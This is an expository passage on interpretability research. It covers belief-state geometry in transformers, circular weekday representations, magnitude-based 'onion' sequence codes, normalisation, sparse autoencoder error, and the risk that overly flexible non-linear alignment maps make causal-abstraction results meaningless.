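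A belief state is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The hidden states are discrete, like weekdays, but each point between the corners has an exact meaning.

For a more complicated process with three hidden states, the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal pattern in the triangle. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle that reproduced this pattern. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the pattern collapse to the centre.

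In another process, several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's activations, taken from all layers together, matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between predictions. So the geometry doesn't just copy the output probabilities, though such copying could explain the smooth weekday curve at layer 28. But these were small models trained only on artificial sequences, and a regression can't show how a model uses the information in its activations.

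### Averages, positions and colours

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found continuous representations in Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the distribution, and as the mean varied from 300 to 700, its activations lay on a smooth curve. A mean of 350 is as natural an input as 300 or 400, so ordinary inputs reach the intermediate points. Linear probes for different means also changed gradually along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues note that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not do this, because those categories do not lie on a continuum.

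Moving an activation in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the model's predictions too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving it along the curve instead kept the spread much closer to its original value. This experiment changed the last layer, so on its own it has the same weakness as the smooth steering of weekdays. The intermediate activations also arise without any steering, which is better evidence for continuity.

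Sarfati and colleagues also could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding one contribution for the mean and another for the spread. So if the mean and spread are separate features, they do not combine by addition. Treating them as one feature with two coordinates avoids this problem, which is another reason to allow multidimensional features.

The evidence from vision is similar but less complete. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Moving an activation along a fitted curve made the car go smoothly uphill, while moving it along a straight path produced blurred images and then a jump. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text placed images changing from yellow to red in a way consistent with continuity. Training with language could instead have pushed the images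 into separate categories that match words.

### What follows for the weekday circle

If the weekdays are represented only as discrete points, that is evidence against a continuous feature but not against a multidimensional one. Engels and colleagues say that their irreducibility scores do not require continuity, although points between the days would lower the mixture index further. Seven tight clusters therefore still count as irreducible by those scores, even if the points between them mean nothing. The earlier experiments that changed the day using only two numbers also remain valid, because they placed the new point at the position of an actual day.

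But the result removes Olah's reason for preferring one feature to seven. Seven rays in Llama seem to have a special status, which no ray would have in a continuous feature. Along each of the seven, the day stays the same while the model's confidence changes, as would happen with seven ordinary features whose intensity is represented by scaling. Someone who prefers single directions can therefore list all seven, and needs the statistics of text only to explain why they form a ring.

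The fitted curve includes points between the days that may represent nothing, which is a problem for those who treat the whole shape as the unit, although the order of the days and the distances between them still need explaining. The problem may not affect every calendar circle. The loop of dates that Modell and colleagues found in an OpenAI embedding model represents individual days of the year, so it has many natural points between the first of one month and the first of the next.

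## Whether magnitude codes occur in large models, and how one could tell

Language models contain circular representations of days and months, but researchers have found magnitude-based "onion" codes only in small recurrent networks (GRUs) trained to repeat sequences. Only the smallest of these relied on the code, while the larger ones used a separate subspace for each position. Large language models might not need such a code, or they might be as short of space as the smallest GRUs and use one too.

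### Does more capacity make the code unnecessary?

The GRUs seem to support the first conclusion. The repeat task has about 300 combinations of token and position, and separate subspaces became the main solution at a size of 512, the smallest size tested above 300. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so they could easily give every combination in this task its own direction.

But language models also represent far more than 30 symbols in nine places. Csordás and colleagues argue that these models fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so the pressure to compress may be just as strong. Garg and colleagues give formulas for the number of dimensions needed when *k* out of *m* features are active, which allow a rough comparison. The table's figures for the language model are based on an assumed 131,000 features, the size of one published dictionary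 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 60 active at once.

| | Dimensions needed with any decoder | Dimensions needed for linear probes | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task (9 of 270) | about 30 | about 450 | 64 in a small GRU |
| Language model (60 of 131,000) | about 460 | about 42,000 | fewer than 5,000 |

Both networks have enough room to store the information but not enough to guarantee that linear probes can read all of it. This is weaker support for the second conclusion than it seems, because the formulas leave out constant factors and allow for the worst combination of features. If the features in a space of 4,000 dimensions have random directions and a strength of 1, the other 59 typically add an error of only about 0.12 to a probe's reading of one feature. The GRUs of size 64 that received no feedback also stored their tokens mostly linearly, although the table suggests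 that they had too little room.

A network that is short of space doesn't necessarily need an onion code, because ordinary superposition with a more complicated decoder would also save space. An onion code helps when a single vector has to hold a sequence that the network will read in order, as in the GRUs. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the text, and its attention heads can look up any of them directly, so it has less reason to pack a sequence into one vector.

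### No direct test yet

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the onion code in a transformer or a state-space model. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models, such as Mamba, which are a newer kind of recurrent network. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion code only for GRUs, and the nearest later test, by Momeni and colleagues, used an LSTM with 128 units.

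Research on copying is relevant to this question but does not answer it. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) compares Mamba models on a copying task. With 12 layers and a width of 1,024, Mamba copied nothing correctly. Doubling the number of layers raised its accuracy to 16%, while increasing the width to 1,408 raised it to 100% with the same number of parameters as the deeper model. So the narrow models did not make up for their lack of width by learning a compact code that worked. However, Mamba learned the task only within a narrow range of learning rates, so the narrow models may have failed because they trained badly. The comparison also measures only accuracy, so it does not show how the successful model stores its tokens.

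Copying can also be explained without a magnitude code. In a construction analysed in *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025), the first layer adds a position vector to each token's vector, and the second uses the position vectors as keys to look up the right token, so a direction marks the position. For transformers, *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) distinguishes position information that acts through the attention weights from position information that transforms the copied vectors. Shrinking each vector according to its position would be a transformation of the second kind, but the paper proves that a different one, based on modular arithmetic, is enough for copying. Both papers derive what a network could do, and a trained network may do something else.

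*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the length of Mamba's whole state grows as a pattern repeats, which is different from a change in the relative sizes of the contributions inside it.

### Would normalisation erase the code?

Rescaling an activation vector in a transformer can remove information, even though it leaves the relative sizes of the contributions to that vector unchanged. RMSNorm, a common method, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight. Nobody has tested how this affects an onion code in a transformer, so what follows is reasoning from the formula.

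In the earlier example, the tokens are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The sequence a, b, c is encoded as (0.91, 0.3), and dividing by its root mean square of 0.68 gives (1.34, 0.44). The three contributions now have sizes 1.48, 0.44 and 0.13, in the same ratio as before.

Some sequences become indistinguishable, though. The sequence a, a, a gives the vector (1.39, 0) and a, a, c gives (1.21, 0), and normalisation turns both into (1.41, 0). When all the contributions lie along one line, they merge into a single number, and the sequences differ only in the size of that number. A network can avoid this by keeping a component of fixed size in the vector. If a third coordinate is always 1 before normalisation, the two sequences become (1.41, 0, 1.01) and (1.34, 0, 1.10), which a later layer can tell apart.

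The same fixed coordinate would help with peeling. In designs such as GPT-2, a layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalised original. To remove the first token, the layer has to subtract the right amount from the original, and it can compute that amount only if the copy contains a reference for the original's size.

Interference from other features may be a greater obstacle than normalisation. The third token in the example has a size of 0.09, less than the typical error of 0.12 calculated above for 60 active features. A network could reduce this error by spreading the code over many dimensions with few other features or by removing the other features first, but a deep onion would be hard to maintain in a crowded residual stream.

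Experiments on whole vectors show that transformers can be sensitive to length despite normalisation. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the length or the direction of activations in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, moving them the same distance in both cases. For a small move, changing the direction increased the model's prediction error about 43 times as much as changing the length.

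The effect was reversed on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "the dogs run" over "the dogs runs". A larger change in length reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while an equally large change in direction reduced it only to 87.9%. Oddly, the change in direction hardly affected agreement even though it nearly doubled the model's overall prediction error, so the result needs replication. Models with RMSNorm also showed a different pattern.

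Changing the stream's length can matter because later layers add their outputs to it, and those outputs become relatively larger or smaller. But this experiment would not detect an onion code, because that requires scaling one item's contribution and leaving the others alone.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If large models contain codes that dictionaries of directions cannot describe, those codes might appear in the part of the activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They subtracted the reconstruction from each activation vector and fitted a linear map to predict the remaining error from the original activation. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the non-linear error.

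The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Larger dictionaries had less linear error, as one would expect if they learned some of the missing features. But in the middle layers of Gemma, the non-linear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active vectors stayed the same. In some other layers, it fell slightly.

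Engels and colleagues think that most of this constant remainder is probably error that the autoencoder itself introduces, rather than features that are not directions. Suppose an autoencoder ignores a feature whenever its strength is below 0.1 and reconstructs it perfectly otherwise. The error then equals the feature's strength below 0.1 and is zero above it, so it is not a linear function of the strength, even though the feature is an ordinary direction.

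To test their interpretation, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are known to be sums of directions. They passed these activations through the autoencoder again, adding random noise either to the activations, to represent content that no short sum of directions can describe, or to the output, to represent the autoencoder's own mistakes. Their estimates of the two quantities had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise. The method did less well on artificial data made from random directions, and it assumes that the autoencoder's mistakes cannot be predicted linearly.

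Other experiments show that the two kinds of error differ but do not identify their causes. New autoencoders trained on the non-linear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the linear error. Features from the non-linear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing coefficients for the existing dictionary reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the non-linear part, so poor coefficients alone probably do not explain the non-linear error. Other possible causes include inaccurate dictionary vectors, components that really are non-linear, and curved features that the dictionary covers badly.

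Even a good measurement of non-linear error would be a poor test for onion codes, because an onion code could be in the linear error instead. The code's contributions add up within a subspace, and if the dictionary misses that subspace entirely, a linear map can copy everything in it. Engels and colleagues make the same point about any dense content in a subspace perpendicular to the features the autoencoder has learned.

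A dictionary could also reconstruct an onion code without error. For example, a dictionary with the vectors a and b reconstructs (0.91, 0.3) perfectly as 0.91 times a plus 0.3 times b. Someone reading these coefficients would see a strong "a" and a weak "b" and miss that the sequence is a, b, c, because the only sign of the third token is that the first coefficient is 0.91 instead of 1. Perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that researchers have understood the code, just as unexplained error does not show that the code is non-linear.

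### When a map is too flexible

Researchers who suspect a non-linear code can search for it with non-linear tools. The framework that Csordás and colleagues use allows any invertible function to convert an activation vector into features. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any such function can make a successful result meaningless.

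They studied *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm:

1. An alignment map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm.
2. Researchers replace these coordinates with their values from another input and convert the result back into activations.
3. They check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

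Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers. Csordás and colleagues used this kind of search, with a rotation as the map, to look for separate subspaces.

Sutter and colleagues proved that when the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map always exists between a network and any algorithm for the task it solves, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
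- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The proof works because each activation identifies its input, so the map can act as an enormous lookup table that finds the input, calculates the value of any variable in the algorithm and writes it into a coordinate. After a replacement, the map returns an activation that makes the network give the required answer. None of this shows how the network normally finds the answer.

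The last assumption excludes networks that cannot do the task, but the experiments gave similar results for them. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. On a simpler task, comparing whether two pairs of vectors match, the most flexible map reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. Much of the computation must therefore have happened in the maps.

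The accuracy of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's performance more closely during training and became nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured linear representations but could not formally justify the inference. Preferring linear maps because they are simple would also assume the conclusion, since a search restricted to linear maps cannot find an onion representation.

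A partial remedy is to test the map on cases unlike those it was trained on. The non-linear map did badly when the training and test sentences used different names, but it worked on new sentences with familiar names. Ordinary held-out data may therefore not be enough to reveal that a map succeeds by memorising.

### Making a non-linear claim testable

The onion edit avoids most of this problem because a short formula, fixed in advance, sets the scale for each position. For a GRU of size 64, the edit has 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, or 2,176 adjustable numbers. A rotation of the same space has 2,016, not counting the choice of which axes to assign to each position. This difference is too small to explain why the onion edit usually worked and rotation-based swaps almost never did.

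The onion formula can also predict edits for combinations of token and position that are missing from the training data. Learning a separate vector for every combination would take 17,280 numbers and could not do this. To test the formula, a researcher could leave out every example with the token "b" in seventh place, learn the vector for "b" from other positions and the scale for seventh place from other tokens, and then use them to predict the edit. If the edit failed on the missing combinations, the code would not be an onion, even if the formula fitted the other combinations well.

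The claim must also specify which changes to a representation preserve its meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) requires this of any claim about representations, linear or not. Rotating every state of a GRU and adjusting its weights to match would leave an onion code intact, but doubling one state can make it encode a different sequence. In a transformer that normalises its vectors, the doubled state might mean the same as the original. A claim about onion codes in transformers therefore differs slightly from the claim about GRUs, and researchers should state the difference before looking for these codes.

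Wattenberg and Viégas describe a wider family of codes that could guide such a search. In what they call additive matrix binding, a network stores items **y**₁, **y**₂ and so on as

**r** = A₁**y**₁ + A₂**y**₂ + …,

with one matrix for each position. This family includes onions, in which each matrix only shrinks its item, the spiral that Momeni and colleagues found, and separate directions for each position, which unrelated rotations would give. Researchers could estimate the matrices from a model and see where in this range they fall, instead of asking only whether the code is linear.

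A sparse autoencoder should give different results for the two ends of the range, unrelated rotations and onions. With unrelated rotations, Wattenberg and Viégas expect it to find "echo features", which are separate vectors for the same item in different positions. In an onion, these vectors all point the same way, so the dictionary would have one entry per item, and only its coefficient would vary with position. If a model clearly remembers the order but the autoencoder finds no echo features, that would be a reason to try the onion edit on that model.

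A good first step would be to train a transformer or state-space model on the repeat task with a bottleneck that forces one vector to hold the whole sequence. Researchers could vary the vector's width and compare the onion edit with swaps of separate subspaces. Testing a state-space model would show whether the code depends on the particular gates of a GRU, while testing a transformer would show whether it can survive normalisation. The edit would count as evidence for an onion only if it worked on missing combinations where the swaps fail, and failed on the same network with random weights.
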